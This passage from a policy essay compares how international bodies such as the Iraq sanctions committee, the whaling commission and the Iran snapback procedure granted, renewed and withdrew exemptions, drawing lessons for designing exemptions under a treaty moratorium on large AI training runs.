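The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company or government that wants to explore an area submits a plan of work, and the Authority's expert Legal and Technical Commission reviews it. If the commission recommends the plan, the Authority's 36-member Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it. If the Council takes no decision within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan passes. States adopted this rule in the 1994 agreement that brought industrialised countries into the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

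Besides reaching two thirds, the vote to reject must include a majority in each of four groups of Council members. Three of these groups have four members each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters of those minerals from land. If two members of one such group support a plan, its opponents can't win a majority there, so two states could in principle prevent a rejection that the other 34 voted for.

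If the commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the default reverses, and the plan fails unless the Council votes to approve it. The commission's experts therefore determine which side has to gather the votes, which probably settles the outcome in most cases.

Opponents of deep-sea mining complain that the Authority approves every application to explore. The Authority replies that the commission does the real examination before the Council sees a plan. Its exploration regulations partly support this. When the commission finds fault with a plan, it must tell the applicant why, and the applicant has 45 days to amend it. Applicants can therefore improve or drop weak plans without a formal refusal.

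To choose between these accounts, outsiders would need to know how often the commission sent plans back, what applicants changed and how many gave up. The commission does much of its work in closed meetings, so outsiders have little of this information. The experts who reviewed methyl bromide at least published how many tonnes they had cut.

The critics have the stronger argument about the rule itself, even if the commission is thorough. The Council is supposed to be the political check on the experts, but it can hardly ever use its power to refuse. This gives investors security, which was much of the rule's purpose. A moratorium that copied the rule would leave nearly the whole decision on an exemption to its technical staff. The MIRI draft at least lets either power overrule the staff with a veto.

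## Did the UN's no-objection committees examine what they approved?

The UN committee that approved exports to Iraq used a silence procedure, and its work is unusually well documented. Its members examined contracts closely for anything that might help Iraq build weapons, and by July 2002 they were holding up 2,200 contracts worth almost $5.5 billion. But they gave very little attention to prices, even when UN staff warned them, and Iraq used inflated prices to collect illegal payments from suppliers.

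The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It left exemptions to a committee with one representative from each of the Council's fifteen members. From December 1996, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil and spend most of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The money went into a UN-controlled account, and the committee reviewed the purchases.

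After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, allegations of corruption led the UN's secretary-general to appoint the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. Its report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), draws on more than 1,100 interviews and is the best source on how the Security Council's Iraq committee worked. The Council can act with nine votes if no permanent member objects, but the Iraq committee chose consensus at its second meeting, and its minutes don't make clear why.

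### From the exporter to the committee

Suppose a French company agreed to sell water pumps to an Iraqi ministry. France's UN mission would submit the contract to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN staff who ran the scheme from 1997. Customs experts there checked the price, whether the pumps belonged to an agreed category of humanitarian supplies, and whether the account held enough money. They then sent a report to the committee's fifteen members, who had two days to object to food or medicine and seven days for anything else. If nobody responded, the contract passed. Any member could put it on hold or block it.

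The office had received about 17,500 applications by March 2000, or roughly a hundred a week. Few members read them. American officials sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. Britain did a similar review, as did Germany and Japan while they were on the Council. The Netherlands, Norway and Syria never placed a hold. American and British officials estimated that the United States placed about 90% of the holds and Britain the rest.

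Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador to the UN, later wrote that only those two governments received the complete contracts, because only they had asked for them. He was defending France's conduct, but a UN official told the inquiry much the same about the later years.

The Iraq committee had fifteen members, but usually only two of them regularly read the requests. If each reader catches 70% of unsound requests, as in the earlier example of ten states, 9% get past both, and the thirteen silent members do not reduce that share.

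### What a hold could stop

Contracts usually went on hold because they lacked technical specifications or because Iraq might use the goods for something else, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002). The United States also held contracts with companies it suspected of being fronts for the Iraqi government. Sometimes it needed more time to read the documents. Seven days is little time for several agencies to study a technical contract, and a hold was an easy way to extend it.

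GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) explains that members had to hold a whole shipment even if they objected to only one item in it. A hold could also last for years. In December 2000 the committee held a contract for gas turbines to generate electricity in northern Iraq. The United Nations reported in October 2002 that experts had found nothing in it that required the committee's review.

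The peak figures come from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* of 16 July 2002. Of the 2,200 held contracts, 1,524 were for humanitarian supplies and 676 for oil industry equipment. Together they made up about 13% of the value of all contracts approved or on hold. The process looked far more generous when measured by the number of contracts. Peter Hain, a British minister, told the UK Parliament in March 2000 that over 96% of contracts had been approved and that Britain had only 166 on hold. As with CoCom, large and important sales could face long delays even when the approval rate was high.

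Accounts differ on whether the holds were justified. Gordon (2016) argues in *Due Process and the Iraq Sanctions* that the United States wanted to put enough economic pressure on Iraq to bring down its government, and that closed meetings and the lack of published criteria let it take positions it could not have defended in public. Gordon's examples of blocked goods include child vaccines, toothpaste and cheese-making equipment. A Dutch official also told Volcker's inquiry that the United States used holds to pursue regime change. A Portuguese official, however, considered the American and British holds restrictive but not arbitrary, since only those two governments had the staff to screen the contracts.

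Both accounts may be partly true. A government with many weapons experts will find more reasons for concern than one with none, and a government that wants the sanctions to hurt will not rush to resolve those concerns.

### Seventy warnings about prices

Iraq chose its own suppliers, which let it take cash out of the UN-controlled account. It agreed to overpay a supplier, often by about 10%, and the supplier passed the difference to Iraqi officials or to bank accounts abroad. In 2001 and 2002 UN customs experts told the committee about doubtful prices in at least 70 contracts. The school desks in one cost about 50% more than in earlier applications, and the computers in another cost about twice the normal market price.

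The Independent Inquiry Committee found that members had placed only one of the seventy contracts on hold because of its price. Iraq demanded kickbacks totaling about $9.2 million on at least 45 of them.

The committee did not have to approve all seventy contracts, because UN staff approved at least 28 under simpler procedures that the Council introduced in 1999 and 2002. The United States held 33 of the seventy, all but one for reasons other than price. American officials therefore saw many of these contracts and were looking for weapons technology. One of them told the inquiry that an overpriced contract nearly always raised a more serious concern too, which became the official reason for the hold, so the count may miss some holds that were partly about price.

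The warnings were also weak. Only eleven of the seventy reports went much beyond noting that a price seemed high. UN staff often asked suppliers to explain high prices and passed on the answers without assessing them. One such answer attributed a price partly to "better negotiation with the client". The inquiry found no sign that committee members had asked for a fuller analysis.

In April 2001 Britain, without prompting from staff, wrote to the UN office about fifteen contracts with payment clauses that could hide kickbacks. It didn't send the letter to the whole committee because, a British official said, it would have become "yet another agenda item in limbo". Britain had let most of the contracts through without a hold because Iraqis needed the goods, and had held the rest for only about a day. Fourteen eventually received approval, and suppliers fulfilled eleven. Iraq demanded kickbacks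 on ten of those and collected them on at least seven.

### How one committee could be both slow and careless

Committee members and UN staff each left it to the other to deal with prices. The UN office believed it had to assess prices but had no power to withhold a contract over price. Several governments told the inquiry that pricing was the office's job. In 1996 the United States had proposed special examiners who would compare each contract with world prices and look for signs of fraud. The final procedures gave UN staff only the vaguer task of examining "the details of price and value". The inquiry could not establish why the stronger version was dropped.

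France, Russia and China also criticised the United States and Britain for the suffering that delays from holds caused. The two governments accepted this criticism when blocking possible weapons parts, but Britain told the inquiry that it had been "politically impossible to sustain holds on the basis of price alone" without support from the UN office. Late deliveries and inflated prices hurt Iraqis, yet Iraq could not attend the committee's meetings.

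The reviewers' priorities were reasonable if weapons components were much more dangerous than overpriced goods. But the inquiry pointed out that illegal income could have helped Iraq buy smuggled weapons more dangerous than anything in the contracts placed on hold. GAO estimated that Iraq earned $2.3 billion from illegal surcharges on oil and commissions on contracts between 1997 and 2001.

The committee's rules made the problem harder to correct, because one member could stop a contract but all fifteen had to agree before the committee could act against kickbacks in general. In March 2001 the United States presented proposals, including a letter warning suppliers not to pay kickbacks. France and Russia said they were waiting for instructions from their capitals, and the committee never adopted any of the proposals. Russian officials maintained that there was no credible evidence to investigate,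 and the committee could not agree to look for evidence. An American official told the inquiry that "we cancelled each other out". The committee held about thirty more formal meetings before the war without discussing kickbacks on humanitarian contracts.

The review of an AI exemption could fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer asks for 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a medical model that needs only 2 × 10^24, and plans to use the rest to train something else. Reviewers who search the data for dangerous biology may find nothing wrong and never ask whether the model needs that much computation. To prevent this, the treaty could assign that question to a named group of experts and let them refuse to circulate a request until they have an answer. A single member should also be able to start an inquiry, since an inquiry does much less harm than a wrongly approved run.

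### Limiting review to a list

In December 1999 the Council let UN staff approve goods on a "green list", such as food and medicine, without asking the committee. Most contracts still went to the members, and the backlog grew. Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) reported in February that holds had reached a record $5.3 billion, nearly all of them placed by the United States.

The Council reversed this approach on 14 May 2002, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1409, according to the United Nations. Until then, a contract had needed the committee's approval unless all its goods were on a list of harmless items. Under the resolution, it needed that approval only if it contained something on the Goods Review List, which named items with possible military uses. UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA checked each contract against the list, and if they found no listed or military goods, UN staff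 approved it. A listed item no longer had to delay the rest of its shipment.

The reform also applied to contracts already on hold. UN staff returned those with known dual-use goods to the governments that had submitted them and sent the rest to the inspectors. The table shows the position at the end of 2002, using figures from the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003).

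| Formerly held contracts that inspectors reassessed | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No listed goods, so UN staff approved them | 969 | over $1.6 billion |
| Inspectors still had questions | 753 | almost $2.6 billion |
| All reassessed contracts | 1,860 | almost $4.7 billion |

Inspectors found listed goods in only 119 of the contracts that had been on hold, about 6% of those they reassessed. The share would probably have been higher if UN staff had not already returned the contracts with known dual-use goods. Even so, more than half of the reassessed contracts were harmless by a standard that all fifteen Council members, including the United States, had just accepted. By early February 2003, the UN Office of the Iraq Programme had approved 1,023 formerly held contracts worth more than $1.9 billion.

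The committee was strict about the few cases it still received. By the end of 2002 it had finished processing 74 applications that contained listed goods and had rejected 53 of them. The shorter list may have helped members concentrate on doubtful cases, as American officials had hoped, but many of these applications were left over from the old holds and so were unusually contentious.

The reform did not end the delays. The UN had predicted in July that holds would disappear, but six months later 753 contracts were still waiting for answers to the inspectors' questions. Approval didn't guarantee delivery either. In July 2002 about a thousand approved contracts, worth $2 billion, were unfunded because Iraq was selling too little oil.

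The dispute then moved to what the list should contain. The Arms Control Association's *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised* reports that the Council expanded it on 30 December, at the request of the United States, by 13 votes to none. Two of the fifteen members did not vote in favour, so the change would not necessarily have passed in a committee that needed consensus. Gordon objects that the list also hid which government was behind a refusal, because the whole committee now applied restrictions that the United States had wanted.

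The reform did not increase scrutiny of prices, because it moved most approvals to an office that did not think it could refuse a contract for being too expensive. After the invasion, the UN and the occupying authorities renegotiated the outstanding contracts to remove the kickbacks. These included at least nine of the seventy flagged contracts, and each was reduced by about 10%, so UN staff could evidently identify the excess when instructed to remove it.

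A moratorium could use a list of this kind for exemptions, but it would be harder to write. Weapons inspectors know which pumps and chemicals a weapons programme needs. A large AI model's abilities are much harder to predict, so a list of dangerous data or training methods could miss something important. The 1999 approach, a short list of exempt types with full review for everything else, seems safer for the largest training runs. A list of dangerous features would suit smaller medical models, because a missed danger would probably do less harm.

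### Should a hold need reasons and an expiry date?

The Iraq committee's holds had no time limit. American officials came under growing pressure to explain theirs, and the UN office sorted members' reasons into standard categories, which did not include price. Press coverage had more effect. According to Gordon, American officials sought a new procedure after they were embarrassed by press reports that they had blocked child vaccines.

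A duty to give technical reasons would have helped suppliers most when the problem was a missing specification, since they could have sent it. It would not have stopped a government that wanted to delay, but it would have let other members judge whether that government's questions made sense.

A limit like the six months in the Haiti committee's guidelines would have ended the hold on the gas turbines in June 2001 unless whoever placed it objected outright. This would have forced a decision, but a reviewer that runs out of time may refuse a request it would otherwise have kept studying. The Iraq committee was willing to refuse. Of the 8,898 applications outside the Oil-for-Food Programme that it handled under its no-objection procedure in 2002, it approved 3,847, held 831 and blocked 4,218, according to the UN Security Council. Many of these sales would presumably have given Iraq a way to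 trade outside the UN account, which may explain why the committee blocked so many.

An expiry date can therefore turn a delay into either a refusal or an approval. For a dangerous training run, refusal is the better default when the hold expires, provided the developer can apply again. For a narrow medical model, the treaty could send an expired hold to a vote, so that the state with doubts would have to persuade others.

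### Aid to North Korea

UN sanctions on North Korea are so broad that even ordinary aid can need a sanctions committee's approval. Resolution 2397, which the Security Council adopted in December 2017, bans exports of machinery, vehicles and metal goods to the country. An aid agency that wants to send well-drilling equipment therefore needs an exemption from a committee of all fifteen Council members, which decides by consensus and normally treats silence as consent.

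In 2018, aid agencies complained that approvals took months. That August, the committee published instructions on what a request should contain, including specifications, quantities, shipping plans and safeguards against diversion. Approvals generally became faster afterwards, although better applications and a change in American policy may both have contributed. The committee also publishes its approval letters, so agencies can consult earlier approvals, a record that CoCom's applicants did not have.

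Exemptions lasted six months until 2020, when the committee extended the term to nine. A short term limits the risk that somebody diverts the goods, but an agency whose shipment is late has to ask again. Developers of exempted AI models would have the same problem if chips arrived late or a training run failed halfway through.

In December 2022 the Council went further and removed the need for many requests. Resolution 2664 created a standing exemption from UN asset freezes, which forbid anyone to provide money or other resources to listed people and organisations. UN agencies and certain other humanitarian organisations may now make payments and supply goods their work requires without asking a committee first. Fourteen members voted in favour and India abstained. The exemption covers only asset freezes, so the drilling equipment for North Korea still needs approval.

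This removes the delay because nobody reviews each payment beforehand. Instead, providers must make reasonable efforts to keep benefits away from the people under sanctions. That is a sensible trade-off when a mistake means that some aid money reaches the wrong people. A similar exemption for AI safety institutes would let them train models above the cap without asking permission, and a mistake there could be far more serious. States would at least want a second, higher cap for such runs.

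### The nuclear deal's two deadlines

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted most UN sanctions but kept controls on sales of nuclear-related goods. Iran had wanted all sanctions to end, and a sanctions committee would have looked too much like the old system, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the companion website to a book on the Council's practice. Governments instead sent proposed sales through a two-stage procurement channel.

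A working group of the deal's parties, including Iran, reviewed each proposal first. It normally had 20 working days, which it could extend to 30. If no party disapproved in that time, the group recommended approval. If a party disapproved, any two parties could refer the sale to the deal's Joint Commission, which had ten working days to approve it by consensus. Without that approval, the recommendation was to refuse the sale.

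Under Resolution 2231, the recommendation, whether to approve or refuse, then took effect unless the Security Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the first stage. A few sanctions committees have used a comparable rule called negative consensus, under which a decision passes unless all members reject it, though *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* notes that this practice is not widespread.

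The Iran channel gave an exporter an answer within about five weeks in a simple case. The parties most worried about Iran's nuclear work had seats in the group that read each proposal, at least until the United States left the deal in 2018, and one disapproval was normally enough to stop a sale. A government that missed the first deadline could not easily recover its veto at the second. This is close to what a moratorium would need, but the channel had a light workload. It received only a few dozen proposals in its first years and approved most of them, whereas the Iraq committee received about a hundred applications a week. United Nations meeting records show that by 2026 Security Council members disagreed about whether the old sanctions on Iran had returned.

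That dispute has since disrupted the Council's other committees. All fifteen Council members choose the committees' chairs together, and by August 2026 they had gone eight months without agreeing on any for that year. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that the elected members complained of delayed decisions while the Council's monthly presidents served as caretaker chairs. An analyst at the International Crisis Group blamed Russia, implicitly backed by China. A moratorium that relies on a chair to circulate requests should fill the post by automatic rotation, because a state that can block a chair's appointment may be able to delay every exemption without placing a hold on any.

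## Who must agree for an exemption to be renewed or withdrawn?

Suppose thirty states have exempted a class of medical models from a training moratorium, and two years later eleven of them decide the models are dangerous. Decisions need two thirds of the thirty, or twenty votes. If the exemption lapses on a fixed date unless the states renew it, the eleven can end it by voting against renewal. If it continues until the states revoke it, the eleven need nine more votes to end it, and any eleven states that support the exemption can keep it in place indefinitely.

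| What happens if states take no decision | Votes needed to keep the exemption | Votes needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses | 20 | 11, by blocking renewal |
| It continues | 11, by blocking revocation | 20 |

Whether an exemption continues or lapses without a new decision can therefore matter more than whether approval requires a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. India's nuclear waiver has no expiry date, so one supporter can keep it in force by blocking its withdrawal, whereas the exemptions for methyl bromide ended each year unless the parties approved new ones.

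### Three quarters of the votes, every few years

The International Whaling Commission has 89 member governments and sets binding catch limits in its Schedule. Changing the Schedule takes three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In 1982 the members set the limits for all commercial whaling to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Sellheim's *Quotas, Cultures, and Tensions* notes that they meant this moratorium to last only a few years. But the zero limit has no end date, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes cast can keep it in place.

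Japan tried to change this in 2018 with a package that would have allowed catches from healthy whale stocks. The package lost by 27 votes to 41, and Japan left the commission the following year. The ban was still in place after the commission's latest meeting, which ended in Hobart, Australia, on 2 October 2026. On the last day, Grenada withdrew a draft resolution that offered a path back to commercial whaling (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

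Hunting by indigenous communities is the main exemption to the whaling moratorium. The Schedule sets separate limits for hunts in Greenland, Alaska and Washington State, Chukotka in Russia, and the Caribbean island of Bequia. Until 2018, these limits expired after a few years, and each renewal needed three quarters of the votes. The same threshold that stopped a simple majority from lifting the moratorium therefore let a minority with more than a quarter of the votes block the renewal of its exemptions.

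| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowhead whales for Alaska and Chukotka, May 2002 | 32 | 11 | 2 | 74% |
| Larger limits for Greenland, July 2012 | 25 | 34 | 3 | 42% |
| New limits for all the hunts, with automatic renewal, September 2018 | 58 | 7 | 5 | 89% |

### The bowhead quota of 2002

The catch limits for bowhead whales ran to the end of 2002. That May, the United States and Russia asked the commission to let their native hunters land up to 280 more whales over the next few years. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs described the request as identical to the previous quota, and the commission's scientists agreed that the stock of more than 9,000 whales could sustain the hunt. The request still failed, though it would have passed if one of the eleven opponents had abstained.

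The opponents had few objections to the hunt itself. The International Whaling Commission's *Press Release from 54th Annual Meeting* (2002) reports that some of them argued that Japan should also receive whales for four coastal villages, and stressed that the Alaskan and Chukotkan hunters should have theirs too. Japan had asked for 50 minke whales for those villages at the same meeting and lost by 20 votes to 21. The Japan Whaling Association's *What Was Achieved at the Shimonoseki IWC Meeting* accuses the United States of a double standard. The Animal Welfare Institute's *IWC54 in Shimonoseki, Japan*, written from the opposite side, describes the native quota as a hostage to Japan's request.

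The two sides disagree about who was being unfair, but both describe a bargain over something other than bowheads. Bargaining theory predicts this kind of bargain when a member's consent is required. No single state had a veto in Shimonoseki, but a group of eleven could hold out in the same way because the existing quota was about to expire and the applicants needed a decision.

A second attempt failed on 24 May, according to Scoop's *War Over Whales* (2002), which predicted that the United States would defy the commission because of its treaty obligations to its native whalers. Nunatsiaq News' *Commission bans bowhead whaling in Russia and Alaska* reports that the commission had never before refused to renew an indigenous quota.

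The International Whaling Commission reversed the refusal at a special meeting in Cambridge, England, that October. The members agreed by consensus to a quota of 280 whales for 2003 to 2007, with no more than 67 struck in any year, and promised to review it in the light of new scientific work from 2004 (International Whaling Commission, 2002). Japan's request for minke whales failed again, by 16 votes to 19. The opponents had delayed the quota by nearly five months and, as far as the public record shows, gained a review clause in return.

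Because the old quota ran to the end of the year, the hunters didn't lose a season. But Alaska Public Media's *Reactions from Utqiagvik on a whaling quota rule change* (2018) describes months in which whaling communities thought they might be unable to hunt legally. States could reduce this uncertainty by voting on renewals well before an exemption ends. A hospital group that retrains a diagnostic model every year would then have time to answer objections or make other arrangements.

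### Greenland asks for more

Greenland's case in 2012 was different because most members opposed the request, so it would have failed even under a simple-majority rule. Denmark, which represents Greenland in the commission, asked for larger limits that would have allowed up to 1,326 whales from 2013 to 2018, according to NRDC's *The International Whaling Commission*.

Members objected that the hunts had become partly commercial. Restaurants in Greenland were selling whale meat to tourists, although the exemption exists to feed communities that depend on whaling. Tandon (2012), in *EU votes down Greenland whaling*, reports that every other EU country in the commission voted against Denmark after they failed to agree on a compromise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling, believes Denmark could have won its old limits or slightly higher ones, but put the larger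 request to a vote knowing it would lose. At the same meeting, members renewed the limits for the other three countries, which had asked for no increase. The UK government's *IWC64 UK Commissioners report* explains that Britain supported those hunts because they were sustainable and met a clear need.

The members had good reasons to refuse an increase, but the old limits expired anyway, so the refusal left Greenland with no quota. Greenland kept hunting in 2013 and 2014 under limits it set itself. The expiry date was meant to give the commission control over the hunt, but for those two years it weakened that control.

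In 2014 the commission approved new limits for Greenland of 207 whales a year across five stocks, only slightly fewer than the 221 a year in the 2012 request. An exemption treaty could avoid a similar gap in permission by requiring separate votes on renewal and on any increase. If a developer with permission for 3 × 10^24 FLOP asked for 6 × 10^24 and lost, the parties would still vote on renewing the smaller permission.

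### Renewal without a vote

In 2018 the four countries with indigenous whale hunts proposed that their catch limits be renewed automatically, because they still feared that a minority would vote down a routine renewal and wanted to take the politics out of it. An Alaskan whaling leader told the meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, that no people should be forced to beg for food.

Under the first version, limits would extend automatically every six years from 2026 if the commission's Scientific Committee advised that they would not harm the stock and no country had asked for a change based on need. Chile, Costa Rica and Argentina opposed this clause. Chile pointed to commercial hunting in Greenland and wanted a way to enforce the rules, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). Sellheim, who attended as an observer, thinks some states feared a precedent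 for governments to treat whales as a commodity without the commission regulating the hunt.

Conservation groups made a more procedural complaint. Humane Society International argued that the proposal weakened the commission's power to scrutinise and decide. WWF said that the revised text allowed automatic renewal without settling how the commission would deal with concerns, according to Digital Journal. The International Union for Conservation of Nature suggested approving the new limits immediately and leaving the renewal clause for later. That would probably have won a consensus, but the hunters would have faced another vote.

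The four countries negotiated overnight and added a third condition. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* gives the final text, under which the commission must also find that the country kept to the approved timetable and that its information "represents a status quo continuation of the hunt". With this change the proposal passed easily. All seven opponents were Latin American states, as were four of the five that abstained. The fifth was Gabon.

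The amendment doesn't specify what majority the commission needs to make this finding. If the finding counts as ordinary business, a simple majority would be enough, and a group like the eleven that blocked renewal in 2002 could no longer do so. If opponents could insist on a three-quarters majority, the reform would have changed much less. The text of a moratorium should specify the majority required, because a state that wants to end an exemption will raise the question.

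The commission first used the procedure in Lima in September 2024, and did not have to settle the question because nobody objected. Its members agreed by consensus that the conditions were met and extended the limits for six years from 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) describes the renewal as free of rancour or debate. Committees had examined the hunts before the meeting, so the lack of debate does not necessarily mean that the renewal was rubber-stamped. They had considered, for example, whether an unusual die-off of gray whales affected the safe catch, and concluded that the die-off had ended.

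Automatic renewal, as used for whale quotas, seems a good model for narrow, repetitive exemptions. A permission to retrain a medical model could continue if independent experts found no new danger, the developer did not ask for more computation, and its government had filed its reports on time. The experts would have to give a positive opinion, so the permission would not be renewed if they said nothing. However, under a literal reading of the whaling rule, a country that asks for a larger quota loses automatic renewal for that stock, and could again be left with nothing if its request is rejected.

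### Ending sanctions relief with one vote

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a much quicker way to withdraw a permission, in this case relief from UN sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary Security Council resolution to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators made the Council vote instead on whether the relief should continue.

UN News (2025) explains how this "snapback" worked under Resolution 2231. A party to the deal could notify the Council that another was committing a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could normally use its veto to protect Iran's relief, but under this procedure it could veto the resolution continuing it. A permanent member that was also a party to the deal could therefore both start the process and make sure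 it succeeded.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. France argued that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019 and had exceeded every limit in the deal. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

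China and Russia then proposed to extend the deal and the resolution for six months, until 18 April 2026. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that the proposal failed a week later by the same count. In December 2025, the UN's political affairs chief told the Council that the sanctions had returned on 27 September (DiCarlo, *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*, 2025).

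China, Iran and Russia deny that the UN sanctions returned. In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argue that the three European governments had no standing to use snapback, because they had stopped meeting their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. Britain replies that a party only had to notify the Council of what it believed to be a serious breach. Britain's reading fits the purpose of the clause better, since requiring everyone to accept the complaint first would have restored the veto that the negotiators were trying to avoid. But the deal had no judge whom both sides accepted. The United States had already exposed this weakness in 2020, when it tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal and most Council members refused to recognise the attempt.

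Resolution 2231's expiry date, 18 October 2025, made the dispute worse. According to Security Council Report (2026), China and Russia hold that everything in the resolution ended that day, including the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. The Europeans hold that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions ended, so the sanctions remain in force. Each side could therefore regard the absence of a new decision as confirming its position.

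UN staff put the sanctions list back online, but the Council couldn't easily restore supervision. In March 2026 the United States, as caretaker chair of the sanctions committee, proposed a draft report for a briefing. The committee approves such reports by consensus, and Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that China and Russia objected to holding the briefing. By September nobody had reappointed the committee's panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

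The panel's mandate was due to lapse on 26 September 2026 unless the Council extended it. Eleven members voted for an extension on 17 September, but Russia and China vetoed it (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)), which was enough to end the mandate. The two countries' vetoes could not stop the return of the sanctions in 2025, because the sanctions would return unless the Council voted otherwise.

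For a moratorium, this suggests that an exemption should end unless states renew it, while the mandate of the inspectors who monitor it should continue unless states revoke it. If the mandate also needed renewal, a state could veto it and leave an exempted developer training unobserved.

Snapback also has a serious drawback. If any one state can end an exemption, a developer's investment depends on the most suspicious government in the treaty, or on a competitor's government. States could reduce this risk by letting one member suspend a run for a few weeks but requiring, say, ten of thirty to end it. That would give a worried government time to present its evidence without giving a rival a permanent veto.

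### Trade waivers

Waivers at the World Trade Organization are hard to end early and hard to renew. The rules let a three-quarters majority decide on them, but in practice members decide by consensus, an approach they wrote into their procedures in 1995.

The WTO's founding agreement requires every waiver to state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, its conditions and the date it ends. If a waiver lasts more than a year, members must review it annually to check that the circumstances still exist and the conditions are being met. They can then extend, change or end it.

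Under consensus, the annual review is a much weaker safeguard than an annual expiry. Suppose a member has a five-year waiver and breaks its conditions in the second year. The others can complain at the next review, but the member can block withdrawal and keep the waiver until it expires. When the five years are up, any member can block an extension, perhaps for reasons that have nothing to do with the waiver.

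The negotiation over COVID-19 vaccines shows how long it can take to grant an initial waiver by consensus. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending patents and other intellectual property rules for vaccines, treatments and tests, so that more countries could make them. Opponents, including the European Union, Britain and Switzerland, argued that patents were not the main obstacle to production and that weakening them would discourage research. The United States backed a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines.

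Members agreed on 17 June 2022, 20 months after the proposal, and by then vaccines were no longer scarce. The decision was far narrower than the original request. It mainly helped developing countries authorise production of patented vaccines without the owner's consent, for five years, and it did not cover treatments or tests. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to add those, but had still not agreed by early 2024.

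The waiver's supporters never forced a vote. They reportedly numbered more than a hundred, but the WTO had 164 members and a waiver needed 123 votes, so they might well have lost. A vote would also have done little to make reluctant governments share manufacturing knowledge. Still, the members took 20 months to refuse most of the original request. If the request was sound, that delay was a form of paralysis. Whether or not it was sound, a deadline for a decision would have helped drug makers and health ministries plan.

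The vaccine decision lapses in June 2027 unless members extend it. A single objector can block an extension without giving a reason.

### How quickly could states correct a mistake?

States will sometimes learn something alarming about an exemption after approving it. The table shows who could act on that information under each design, and how soon.

| Design | Who can end the exemption | When |
|---|---|---|
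| Whaling limits before 2018 | Just over a quarter of the votes cast | When the current limits expire, often after five or six years |
| Whaling limits since 2018 | The scientists, by not giving a favourable opinion, or the commission, by finding a condition unmet | Every six years |
| Iran snapback | Any permanent member that is party to the deal | After 30 days |
| WTO waiver during its term | In practice, all members together | At an annual review |
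| WTO waiver at its end | In practice, any one member | On the expiry date |

Three quarters of the whaling commission's members could change the catch limits at any meeting, and the commission has asked its scientists to keep advising on them. But a worried minority would have to wait until the period ended. A shorter term lets a minority correct a mistake sooner, but it also gives the minority more chances to demand concessions in return for renewing a sound exemption.

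Even snapback could be too slow for AI. The German medical model described earlier, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about five weeks to train on a thousand H100 chips. If a state gave notice on the first day and training continued during a 30-day period like the one used for Iran, the developer would finish about 86% of the run before the exemption ended. An annual review would come nearly eleven months after the model was complete. A useful withdrawal clause would have to pause the run on the day of the notice, followed by a quick decision on whether it could resume.

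### A trained model stays trained

Stopping a training run does not undo the training already done. At any point in the run, the developer has a file of parameters that it can save, copy and run, usually on far fewer chips than the training needed. If states end an exemption after the run has finished, they prevent the next run but leave the existing model as capable as it was. A moratorium that covers only training would still allow the developer to use that model.

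An excessive whaling quota is much easier to correct than a mistaken exemption for AI training. Alaskan whalers told the 2018 meeting that the bowhead population was growing by 4% a year. A stock of 9,000 growing at that rate adds about 360 whales in the first year, so it could recover from a moderately excessive quota once the commission lowered the limit. There is no comparable recovery after a dangerous model's exemption lapses. If somebody has stolen or published the model file, states' later decisions may have very little effect on who uses it.

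Iran is a closer comparison, because restoring the sanctions did not remove the uranium it had already enriched. Three weeks later, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had no information on the status of the stockpiles. Inspectors can at least weigh uranium if they are allowed in. A developer can hide copies of a model on ordinary storage drives, so inspectors who watched it delete one copy could not be sure that no others existed.

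The treaty would therefore have to attach conditions before training starts. It could require the developer to keep the parameters at a monitored site, forbid their publication, and require a separate permission to use the finished model, which would lapse unless states renewed it. The MIRI draft defines training to include later adjustment of a finished model, so under such a definition withdrawing the exemption would at least forbid further development.

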